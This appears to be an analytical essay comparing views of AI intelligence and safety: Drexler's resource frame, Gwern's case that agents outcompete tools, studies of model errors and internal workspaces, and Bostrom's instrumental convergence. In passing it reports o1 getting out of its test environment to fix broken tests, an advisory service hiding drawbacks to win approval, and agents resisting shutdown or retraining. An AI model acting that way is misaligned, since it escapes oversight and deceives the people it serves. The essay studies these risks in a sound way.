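The distinction is useful, but it leaves "more intelligent" without a single meaning. No one can rank a fast learner with no skills against a fixed program with many skills without first deciding which property matters. The separation is also less clean than the robot example suggests, since even a frozen model can learn temporarily from the text it is working on.

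### Creatures and resources

*The Resource Frame* describes two ways of thinking about advanced AI. In the creature frame, people expect an intelligent system to have its own goals, protect its existence and resist limits, as animals do. In the resource frame, they see AI as a pool of capabilities that people can shape, combine and direct.

Drexler prefers the resource frame because evolution and AI development select for different things. Evolution selects whole organisms that survive long enough to reproduce, so an animal's abilities either served survival and reproduction or came along with others that did. In AI development, training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on tasks, and researchers keep the designs, data and methods that give useful results. Neither step selects for the model's own survival. Drexler concludes that a drive to survive, which is basic to animals,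 does not arise by default in AI.

| | Evolved animals | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| What undergoes selection | Whole organisms | Parameters, designs and training methods |
| Standard of success | Reproduction | Usefulness for a task |
| Effect of failure | An animal that leaves no offspring contributes nothing further | A poor intermediate version still shows how to adjust the next one |
| Spread of improvements | Within a line of descent, so bats cannot acquire birds' wings | Through copying, publication and shared code |
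| Continuous existence | Necessary | Optional |
| Acting without a request | Necessary | Optional |

*The Resource Frame* calls the resulting default "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. It compares AI with domestic animals such as cattle and dogs, which people bred to be useful rather than to survive in the wild. The comparison is awkward for Drexler because breeders started with animals that already had survival drives, and a sheepdog still gets hungry, defends itself and sometimes runs off. His argument is stronger for a program whose parameters start as random numbers, although a language model then learns much of what it knows from text written by people who want to stay alive.

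Drexler's argument is only about defaults. He accepts that training by trial and error, imitation of people or a company's pursuit of profit can all produce goal-directed systems, and that instrumental convergence applies to systems that do act on final goals.

Training for usefulness can encourage AI systems to persist at tasks, even if they don't seek to survive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems become more driven as developers make them more effective. Its example is OpenAI's model o1, which got out of its test environment to repair broken tests. The model worked around an obstacle that its testers had not asked it to remove, and a developer who rewards finished tasks may well get more of this behavior. The example does not contradict Drexler's claim about survival, since nothing in it suggests that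 o1 wanted to survive.

Some readers find the slogan "a resource, not an entity" unclear and do not see how it supports the claim that people can steer very capable systems. Their complaint seems justified, because the slogan combines several claims. Intelligence is a property and not a thing, but an entity can still have it, just as a person can be strong. A model can also run as thousands of temporary copies with no lasting individual among them. Neither point shows that a particular copy, while it is running, has no goal that it pursues against people's wishes. Steering depends on that claim, and Drexler's evidence for it comes from his argument about selection, not from the slogan.

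### Are definitions by goals too narrow?

*The Resource Frame* also criticises defining intelligence only as achieving goals. Drexler says that writing an insightful answer to a question is surely intelligent, whether or not the writer is pursuing a goal.

This argument works against a definition that requires the system to have its own goal, but it is weaker against Legg and Hutter's, in which the reward comes from the environment. A tester could reward a service for insightful answers or for translations that satisfy a client. Drexler could still object that the formula totals performance over all environments, whereas a service only has to be good at its own job.

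His own description of intelligence lists capabilities that people readily recognise as intelligent in humans or machines, including difficult reasoning, creative synthesis, understanding complex language and adapting to new situations. The list suits an essay about what very capable systems would be like, but it is a weak definition, and it depends on human recognition in a way that Legg and Hutter's formula does not.

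### Jordan's markets

Michael Jordan distinguished infrastructure from the imitation of humans in 2018. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), he objects to using human cognition as the baseline because people are social animals and much of their intelligence comes from society and culture. A language model looks like a single human-like entity, but he thinks it can just as accurately be called a "collectivist" artifact, since its user is indirectly dealing with the huge number of people whose writing went into it.

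Jordan compares emerging AI systems to a market. People and programs in a network for transport or health care exchange data and learn from one another, but they also compete and withhold some of what they know. Collecting more data does not always reveal what they withhold. For example, a buyer can use a larger sample to learn how often a type of product fails, but the supplier can still hide that he did a poor job on a particular item.

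Economists deal with hidden knowledge by designing contracts. Jordan describes work by Stephen Bates and colleagues (2024) on a buyer who tests products before letting them into a marketplace. In a simple version with invented numbers, a supplier pays 10 to enter a test and earns 200 if the product passes. The test passes 5% of bad products and 80% of good ones.

| Product | Expected earnings | Expected profit after the fee |
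|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.05 × 200 = 10 | 0 |
| Good | 0.80 × 200 = 160 | 150 |

A supplier who knows that his product is bad has nothing to gain from entering it, so the mix of products improves before the buyer tests anything. Bates and colleagues proved that contracts prevent this kind of cheating only if their payments behave like e-values. An e-value is a number calculated from test data whose average is at most 1 when the product is bad. Here the supplier of a bad product gets back 20 times the fee with a probability of 0.05, so the average is 20 × 0.05 = 1. If a pass paid 300, which is 30 times the fee, the average would be 1.5, and suppliers could make money by entering many bad products.

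The arrangement sorts good products from bad partly by using knowledge that only the suppliers have. No participant has to understand the whole arrangement, and measuring each participant's intelligence would miss what the contract contributes. A functional definition based on contribution can include the contract's part. But the contract works only because the suppliers can judge their own products and respond to incentives, so some of the intelligence still belongs to the individual suppliers.

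### Models as cultural and social technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares large models with print, library catalogues, markets and bureaucracies. A cultural technology gives people access to what others have written or made. A social technology also condenses information so that many people can coordinate. The standard example, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is a market price. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise will use less of it without needing to know that a mine has flooded.

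Farrell and colleagues think large models summarise an enormous body of human work, as a catalogue does, and can also rearrange it, for instance by turning a plain argument into flowery prose. In their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. People treat the chatbot as a character, just as they put characters in stories, because large impersonal systems are hard to think about.

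Like other summaries, these lose information. Central banks reduced the economy to a few variables before 2008 and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare or new, which could make culture more uniform.

They are less persuasive in claiming that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that more data and computing power will not change this. They say intelligent agents can perceive and act on a changing world, build and revise models of it, and devise new goals. *AI as Social Technology*, which Farrell and Shalizi published in May 2026, still calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Yet by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could work out the hidden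 rules of unfamiliar games by acting and watching what happened, which is a good part of what they say intelligent agents can do. It did not choose to play those games, so the results are little evidence of whether it is self-motivated.

| | Drexler | Jordan | Farrell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | An organisation with specialised teams | A market | Libraries, print, markets and bureaucracies |
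| Where the intelligence is | In the pool of AI services | Partly in individuals, partly in society | In the people whose knowledge the technology carries |
| People's role | Clients who set aims and choose among options | Producers and consumers with interests of their own | Authors, raters and users |
| A main concern | Systems that please people and harm them | Writers and artists who get nothing for their work | Who gains power and money, and whether culture becomes uniform |

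Of these writers, only Drexler says that AI services could be superintelligent. Farrell and colleagues don't consider a language model an intelligent agent any more than a card catalogue is, so they offer an alternative to calling it intelligent rather than a wider definition of the word. Jordan is somewhere between them and is mainly interested in designing better systems. He also points out that the people who supply the data are part of the system and may refuse to take part if they get nothing from it, which is easy to miss in Drexler's picture of clients and services.

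### One bridge, built in two ways

Suppose a city wants a railway bridge across an estuary. It could give the whole project to one AI agent, with a budget, a deadline and authority to sign contracts. The agent would design the bridge, buy the steel, direct the construction and change the plan if the ground proved too soft. It would know the reason for every earlier decision and would never have to wait for anybody.

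*The Resource Frame* proposes what Drexler calls a structured agency architecture, which separates planning, choice, execution and assessment. He says large human organisations already work this way. For the bridge, this architecture might look as follows.

| Stage | What the AI services do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Propose several designs and calculate their strength, cost and effects | Explain what the bridge is for and ask for alternatives |
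| Choice | Compare the designs from different points of view and look for flaws | Choose one or send them all back |
| Execution | Order materials, schedule crews and direct machines, each within its own budget and authority | Approve anything beyond those limits |
| Assessment | Measure the ground, the spending and the structure, and compare them with the plan | Decide whether the plan should change |

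If the ground is too soft, the monitoring service reports it. The planning services might suggest deeper foundations, a lighter deck or a different route, listing the costs and risks of each, and the city decides. Each service is limited in what it may spend and do, but not in how intelligent it is. Drexler thinks a more intelligent service is better in every role.

A planning service could still manipulate the city through its advice. Drexler's remedy is for developers to optimise the service for how good a design would be once the city had chosen it, rather than for the expected result. Suppose a design is worth 100 points to the city if it is built, and the city has a 40% chance of choosing it after an honest description but an 80% chance if the description leaves out the noise. If developers score the service by the expected result, it gets 40 points for honesty and 80 for hiding the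 noise. Under Drexler's remedy, it gets 100 points either way, so it gains nothing from hiding the noise. Drexler warns that competition between developers may still favour appealing advice over good advice.

A single agent and a set of services involve the same technical work. Drexler argues that putting it all inside one agent only hides its complexity. This is fair, but separate services have a drawback. They have to pass information to one another, and a planning service may leave out a seemingly unimportant detail that the building service needs. Drexler also admits that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that keep responding to one another might together behave like an agent that nobody designed.

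### Would agents win anyway?

The best-known case against relying on tools is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which the essayist Gwern first published in 2016. It argues against Holden Karnofsky's proposal that AI should work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays good routes but leaves the driving to someone else. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the best option.

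Gwern argues that customers want results, not advice, and that people slow the work down. If people account for a share *f* of the time a process takes, removing them can make it at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Removing the person from a trading program that spends half its time waiting for one can at most double its speed, which would be decisive in a market where trades take microseconds. People's share of the time grows as machines get faster. The invented figures below apply this to the bridge, with times in days.

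| Situation | AI work | Human decisions | Construction | Total | Gain in speed without the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 540 | 60 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1.03 times |
| AI work ten times faster | 54 | 60 | 1,200 | 1,314 | 1.05 times |
| Construction also ten times faster | 54 | 60 | 120 | 234 | 1.34 times |
| Design only, with fast AI | 54 | 60 | 0 | 114 | 2.11 times |

People add very little delay to building the city when the work with steel and concrete is slow, but they become the main delay for a firm that sells only designs. Drexler similarly distinguishes tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile, where speed favours machines, from strategic ones, where quality matters more. He says that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one quickly.

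Human oversight can introduce errors as well as delays. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of engines. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves, but later players mainly picked from the engine's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Unlike chess, designing a bridge has no fixed goal. Engineers can't calculate how much a city should pay to keep the view of its harbour, so Drexler has a point when he describes human oversight as part of the design work rather than an obstacle to it. The chess example is more worrying for technical choices, because a council that can't tell whether the foundations are sound will probably approve whatever the services recommend.

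Gwern also argues that agents will be better at thinking than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose to only give advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can also choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to do next. For example, a medical trial that stops when the answer is clear may need far fewer patients than one of fixed size.

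This is a strong argument for letting systems make choices as they work, but most of those choices need no power over the outside world. A design service could decide which simulations to run next without being able to spend the city's money. Drexler's services may also include agents with limited tasks and authority, so Gwern's case against pure tools only partly applies to them. Comparing the best agent with the best tool also ignores the harm an agent can do by acting wrongly. Companies limit which contracts each employee can sign, even though an employee with more authority could in principle do everything that one with less can.

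Drexler's commercial case has a different weakness. In 2019 he wrote that AGI agents offered "no compelling value", because services could supply the same abilities. But services need someone to define their tasks, and an investor who simply wants more money may prefer a system that looks for opportunities by itself. Drexler did expect people to build AGI agents unless someone prevented it. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* reports that AI companies are now trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

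### The evidence from 2026

Drexler expected services such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design to run on largely separate systems, or at least thought they easily could. He was partly wrong about the technology, since a single language model can now translate, write code and discuss a design. He can reply that copies of one model can still fill separate roles with separate limits. But he also says that independent checks depend on diversity among systems, and if the planner and the critic are copies of the same model, they may both miss the same flaw.

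The ARC-AGI-3 results support both sides. Scores rose steeply during 2026 although no person approved the models' moves, so Gwern appears to have been right that agents would become very capable. But Astra did much better when the software around it preserved its reasoning, so a good deal of its performance came from how the parts were put together, as Drexler would expect. These scores can't show whether a city should let the top-scoring model sign contracts, because losing a game does little harm.

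How many agents companies use would not settle the disagreement either, because Drexler counts an agent with a limited task as a service. It would be more useful to know how much money and authority companies give their agents, how long the agents work before a person makes a decision, and how often that person changes anything. If officials approve 99 out of 100 recommendations without reading them, the city's system is in practice much closer to a single agent than to the structured architecture it was designed to be.

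## Are today's language models human-like or alien?

Many of the services Drexler imagined now run on language models, which are hard to classify as either human-like or alien. Their designers did not copy the brain, but the models learned mostly from human writing.

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Knowing about spiders helps it predict the next word in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Developers then train the model to answer like a helpful assistant, using sample conversations and ratings from people or other models. Finally, they give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and strengthen whatever reasoning led to the right answers.

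Pretraining makes a model write as people do, mistakes included. Assistant training then favours one of the many kinds of speaker the model can imitate. The last stage strengthens any reasoning that leads to the right answer, even reasoning that no person would follow.

### Pachocki's argument from origin

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple adjustment a vast number of times, and the result is too complex for anyone to describe in full. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in the brain. Pachocki argues that this training process differs fundamentally from the process that produced human intelligence. Nobody can therefore assume that a model will follow human principles by default, or extend them to new situations as a person would.

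He also considers machine intelligence "not directly comparable to human intelligence". Current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. A model can become very useful or very dangerous without surpassing people at everything. The more human abilities it surpasses, the harder it is to tell exactly how capable it is.

A model is not alien merely because nobody can fully explain it, since nobody fully understands the human brain either. The argument from origin is better, but different processes can produce similar results. Octopuses and humans evolved their eyes separately, yet both focus light through a lens. A different origin is therefore a reason to test for likeness instead of assuming it, which is all that Pachocki's argument requires. His essay does not measure how far models differ from people, but several recent studies do.

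### Different difficulties, similar mistakes

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine wrong answers to Chollet's original ARC puzzles, which use coloured grids. The human answers came from more than 1,700 people, and the machine answers came from Qwen3.5-27B and from GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort. The four model configurations each tried 400 puzzles ten times.

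A puzzle's difficulty for people was a poor guide to its difficulty for either model. LeGris and colleagues compared success rates using a correlation that is 1 if two solvers rank the puzzles in the same order of difficulty and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. It was 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model configuration, but 0.49 to 0.82 between one configuration and another. Three of the four configurations used the same model, which may explain some of their agreement.

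The mistakes themselves were more alike. To analyse them, LeGris and colleagues took a program that solves a puzzle and had a language model suggest small edits. They kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the wrong answer that a person or model had given. Such edits reproduced about half of the human errors they examined and 51% to 63% of the models' errors. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent human error was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

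People and models both tended to settle on rules that were too simple. The table shows how much shorter the programs behind their wrong answers were than the programs the same method produced for correct answers.

| Solver | Correct answers | Extra shortening of the wrong rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 19% |
| People | 60% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 23% |
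| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 29% |

The shortening figure for people covers more puzzles than the figures for the models, so they are only roughly comparable. LeGris and colleagues also trained programs to distinguish human errors from machine errors on the same puzzle. Given one human error and one machine error, the programs correctly picked out which was which 65% to 69% of the time (guessing would give 50%). For the two model configurations that solved more puzzles than people did, the figure was 57% to 63%, which was not reliably better than guessing.

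The method may exaggerate this likeness. It makes small edits to a correct program, so it finds errors that are close to the correct rule, and the strangest errors are probably among those it could not explain. LeGris and colleagues add that their programs describe the rule behind an answer, not how the solver reached it.

Some of the models' slips do seem alien. *ARCANA* (2026), which also uses grid puzzles, describes an answer in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro moved the upper part of a tower of cups one column to the right, out of line with the rest. A person would probably notice this at once, whereas a typical human slip, such as one missing square in a fish's tail, was harder to see. The model wrote its answer as a grid of numbers, where an extra zero in each of the first 13 rows was enough to cause the shift. But GPT-5.2 made a slip much like a person's accidental clicks, and two examples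 do not show how common either kind is.

In mathematics, language models' errors seem to be less varied than people's. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that model-generated errors formed tighter clusters. A statistical summary with ten dimensions captured 62% of the variation among the models' errors and 56% among people's. The difference is modest, but it could matter to schools that use AI for marking, because a program developed on model-generated errors may misjudge those of real students.

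### Speech, reasoning and goals

Psychologists use "wug tests", in which someone gives the plurals of invented words, to find out whether that person has learned a rule instead of memorising examples. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compared people and models on such a test in several languages and found similar overall accuracy. In English, both sometimes gave *sungi* as the plural of *sungus*. Only people replaced *fomputer* with *computer*, made typing errors or added irrelevant words such as "yes".

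People did worst in English, while the models did worst in Catalan. In the paper, the size of a language's community predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did. This makes sense if the models' skill depends on how much text they were trained on, and it suggests that similar answers can come from different ways of learning.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found similar inconsistencies in people and models on short everyday problems, such as what happens to soup after someone turns on the stove. Different models also tended to make the same errors. The researchers had to consider whether some of their online participants were language models, which would make people and machines look more alike than they are.

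Language models don't always agree with people about how serious an error is. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people judged colour and gender errors to be the most serious in a description. Three models gave low marks to descriptions with gender errors but high marks to those with colour errors. Another model, Doubao, ranked the types of error in the same order as people when given only text.

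Models have also learned how people want things. Novels, letters and arguments are full of people who pursue aims, make excuses and bargain, and a model that predicts such text well can continue it as those people would. Pachocki accepts that AI can "simulate facets of human behavior", and he describes training methods that use this ability by focusing a model on the well-behaved part of what it learned in pretraining. But he warns that enough further training on very hard objectives can change that good behaviour to suit the objective. Such training may therefore alter a model's human-like goals more easily than its human-like grammar.

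### A workspace inside Claude

The studies of errors compare answers, but comparing mechanisms requires looking inside the model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked inside Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

They started from global workspace theory, an influential account of conscious access in the brain. It holds that many specialised parts of the brain work at the same time, mostly without our awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that holds only a little at once and that many of these parts can access.

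A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it has a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or part of a word. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to an activation at one layer affects the final layer, from which the model's next word can be calculated:

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final</sub>/∂h<sub>ℓ</sub>

Here h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the activation at layer ℓ and h<sub>final</sub> is the activation at the final layer, either for the same word or for a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts because a single prompt would mainly show what the model was about to write in that case. Multiplying an activation by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and converting the result into words gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. They call this tool the Jacobian lens and the part of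 the activations it picks out the J-space. They then tested whether the J-space has five properties of conscious access in people.

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People can report it | Ask the model to think of a sport and name it, then replace "soccer" with "rugby" in its activations | The model said "rugby". Across many categories, changing the J-space part of a concept put the new item among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, against 5% for the rest of the concept |
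| People can bring it to mind on request | Ask the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copies a sentence about a painting | "Orange" appeared in the J-space, though not in the sentence |
| It serves reasoning | Replace "spider" with "ant" in the question about legs | The answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar changes worked for 70% of 50 questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Many processes can use it | Make the same replacement, such as China for France, in questions about capitals, languages and continents | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 with a stronger change |
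| Routine processing can do without it | Replace "Spanish" with "French" while the model works on a Spanish passage | Asked for an author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish |

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-space items at each position. The strongest version of this change left the model almost unable to answer questions with an unstated middle step, such as the one about spiders. It could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, and it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions.

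These experiments are good evidence because the researchers changed the contents of the J-space and usually got the change in behaviour they predicted. Changing a word that merely accompanied the reasoning would not have this effect. The main weakness is the test of wide use, which failed in nearly half the trials even with the stronger change. Gurnee and colleagues trace most of the failures to concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space to begin with.

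The resemblance is mainly in function. In the brain, signals loop back from later areas to earlier ones, and the theory relies on these loops. A language model has no such loops while it computes a single word, although it can read what it has already written. The model can retrieve information from any earlier point in its text, whereas human working memory fades within seconds. People can hold an image or a planned movement in mind, but the J-space consists of words.

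That last difference may come partly from the tool. The Jacobian lens can find only concepts that match a single word, or part of a word, in the model's vocabulary. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, and the lens would miss anything in the rest that has no human name. A tool that translates everything into words makes it easy to keep assuming that models must reason in natural language, which Ibrahim and Cheng count among the field's anthropomorphic assumptions.

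Some of the findings closely resemble human behavior. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the J-space more often than if they had never mentioned it. People have the same trouble when told not to think of a white bear. In a related experiment, the finished model's J-space contained words such as "failed" in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% before assistant training. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model monitoring its own thinking, but they have not shown that the failure caused these words. The model might have learned from human writing that such attempts usually fail.

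Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings do not demonstrate subjective experience or its absence.

### Two ways to judge a model unfairly

Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias in how researchers interpret test results. One, auxiliary oversight, is treating a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability when some other feature of the test caused it. For example, a researcher might test a model's grammar by asking it to choose between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank tried both methods and found that models often scored better when they compared probabilities. A model may therefore follow a grammatical rule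 that it cannot answer questions about, much as a young child does.

A test can also give people better conditions than models. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. Time to reason can matter just as much. In LeGris and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-120B solved nearly three times as many puzzles at high reasoning effort as at low, with the same parameters.

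Without some limit, a model's defenders could blame the test for every failure. Millière and Rathkopf require that the extra demand actually lower performance and be separate from the ability the researcher wants to test. People can disagree about what counts as separate. When models did badly on Lewis and Mitchell's letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, Webb and colleagues replied that those puzzles require counting, which is not part of reasoning by analogy. A critic could answer that anyone who really understands the analogy should be able to apply it to a new alphabet, even if that takes counting.

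The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a success because the method is not human. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do addition that wraps around at a limit, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The network learned to represent numbers as angles and combine them using trigonometry. Schoolchildren do not add this way, but the method also works for pairs of numbers not in the training examples, so it would be unreasonable to deny that the network can add. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by whether it is general, so, like Block, they would not credit a giant lookup table.

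Hendrycks and colleagues use a human measure because people are the only known example of general intelligence. This reason may seem stronger for models that learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start with human abilities, but they treat these abilities as a guide to what to look for first, not as conditions that every system must meet. This seems right. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, began with a theory of the human brain and found a similar function in a language model that lacks the brain's loops.

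### Bender's objection

The linguist Emily Bender rejects the idea that language models have an intelligence to compare with ours. In a 2020 paper, she and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and takes the place of one of the people. It manages small talk well, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never seen a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they define in terms of what speakers intend to communicate.

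The story has not held up well as a prediction about behaviour, since current models can give sensible advice about many situations that nobody has described to them before. The spider experiment also counts against the view that models only stitch together familiar sequences of words. "Spider" did not appear in the question or the answer, yet replacing it inside the model changed the answer accordingly. But Bender can reply that this result shows only that the model connects "spider" with "8", and that connections between words do not amount to meaning. The experiment also does not show that the model intends to communicate anything.

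Bender also objects to the word "intelligence" for practical reasons. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term that makes a collection of different technologies sound more capable than they are. This is a fair complaint about advertising, but it does not settle whether a particular model can reason, since a company can exaggerate what its product does even if the product does something difficult. Bender has better grounds for withholding the word if "intelligent" has to imply real understanding, as in the dispute over Searle's room.

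### Likeness in origin, behaviour and mechanism

Today's language models are only partly human-like in origin, because they learned from human material through a process unlike human development. Their behaviour is most human-like in their use of language and in some kinds of mistake. It is least human-like in which tasks are hard for them, and "alien" is a reasonable description of that difference. A person who passes a difficult law exam can almost certainly count the pages of a contract, but an employer should not assume that a model that passes the same exam can do so.

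The evidence about mechanism is narrower. Gurnee and colleagues studied one company's models and found an arrangement that performs some functions of a global workspace, using parts that differ from the brain's. This is a modest example of multiple realisability. It somewhat supports calling the models human-like in how they organise information for reasoning, but gives much less reason to assume the rest of their processing resembles ours.

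## Does the choice of definition change the alignment problem?

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, even when the systems are too capable for anyone to check everything they do. The likeness between language models and people would matter a great deal here if human-like systems were safe. Some people hope that a human-like system will be aligned because it will share human values. Others fear that any truly intelligent system will have its own goals and resist control. Both groups infer how a system will behave from a general description of it.

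### From intelligence to goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses about intelligence and goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A very intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi forever. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

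The thesis is plausible partly because Bostrom's "intelligence" is roughly skill at finding means to ends, which can serve any end. Bostrom discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pains and pleasures except those on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit calls such a preference irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning. Someone who defines intelligence to include good sense about what is worth wanting could reject the thesis, but that definition wouldn't make a machine any worse at planning. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* suggests replacing "intelligence" with "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality", which leaves the argument unchanged.

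Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Suppose one agent aims to calculate pi and another to cure a disease. Each will achieve less if somebody switches it off, so each has a reason to prevent this, even if it places no value on its own survival. Each also has a reason to keep its present goal, because an agent reprogrammed to count sand will stop calculating pi. Bostrom thinks keeping the goal is more fundamental than surviving for software, which can copy itself, because losing one copy matters little if another continues the same work.

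Stephen Omohundro described similar "basic drives" in 2008, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. He points out that people don't usually have a drive to file tax returns, but they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with most of their other aims.

Both theses concern agents that act on final goals. Neither shows that an intelligent system must have such goals. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) points out that Bostrom seems to suppose only that a superintelligent AI *could be* programmed with stable and overwhelming final goals. *The Resource Frame* objects that many discussions drop this condition and apply instrumental convergence to anything sufficiently intelligent. Drexler distinguishes acting on a goal from reasoning about it. A historian, for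 example, can work out a general's best plan of attack without carrying it out. Bostrom's argument about survival also requires a goal that extends into the future, so it has little force for a program that answers one question and stops.

Drexler goes further and treats orthogonality as a reason to think that a highly intelligent system may have no goals of its own. Bostrom's thesis doesn't establish this, because it is about which final goals an intelligent system could have, not whether it could have none. Drexler has to rely instead on his argument that AI development selects for usefulness, whereas evolution selected for survival.

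### One safe design

*The Resource Frame* also argues that the two sides of this debate have unequal burdens of proof. According to Drexler, people who think that capable AI is inherently dangerous must show that dangerous autonomy emerges in every sufficiently capable system. He needs to show only that some designs and development paths keep capable systems limited and steerable, because a single safe design would refute the universal claim.

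The logic is valid, but pessimists don't need the universal claim. Bostrom wrote only that "many" intelligent agents are likely to pursue the convergent goals. In the best-known pessimistic book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to a summary by Hiscott (2025), and a default can have exceptions. Drexler also lacks a demonstrated example, since nobody has yet run his architecture with superintelligent parts.

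The danger depends on what developers build. Suppose 20 companies each have an independent 95% chance of building only safe systems. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. A safe design offers little protection if another company doesn't use it.

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar point in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, though not in reply to Drexler. Some of his colleagues argue that one careless or malicious developer could doom humanity even if larger developers had safe AI to help prevent it. Byrnes finds this plausible but hopes it is false. He also expects competition to push developers away from safe designs, because caution and human approval take time. Companies might replace controlled systems with mostly controlled ones, and later with slightly controlled ones.

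Drexler's claim that a safe design is possible still matters for policy. If none were, companies would have nothing to adopt and governments would have nothing to require except a halt. The claim is much weaker as a forecast, and Drexler himself does not predict that AI will be safe. He mainly fears systems that succeed at pleasing people. His example is social media algorithms, which held people's attention, as companies had selected them to do, and in his view caused addiction and polarisation.

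### Training for hard tasks

Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation of why more effective AI systems become more driven doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined. Difficult tasks contain obstacles, and an attempt that stops at the first obstacle fails. Training that strengthens whatever led to success therefore tends to strengthen persistence, such as trying another method or guarding against things that could spoil the result. A system trained this way will behave as if it wants to succeed, whether or not it feels anything. A chess engine, for example, defends its queen and beats its opponents whether or not it really wants to win.

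A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a task has three obstacles, and any one method gets past an obstacle half the time. A system that tries one method at each obstacle finishes the task in 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 12.5%, of its attempts. A system that tries a second method whenever the first fails gets past each obstacle 75% of the time and finishes in 0.75<sup>3</sup>, or about 42%, of its attempts. Training that rewards finished tasks would reinforce persistence over three times as often, even though no developer had asked for it.

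This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to remove the danger by calling AI a tool, and it also explains how a system might come to act on goals that nobody chose to give it. But persisting during a task is much weaker than having a lasting final goal. *The Resource Frame* notes that a system trained to win a game has not learned to "want" to play often, or at all. This distinction protects people less when tasks are long, because a system that works on one project for months has plenty of time in which avoiding interruption would be useful.

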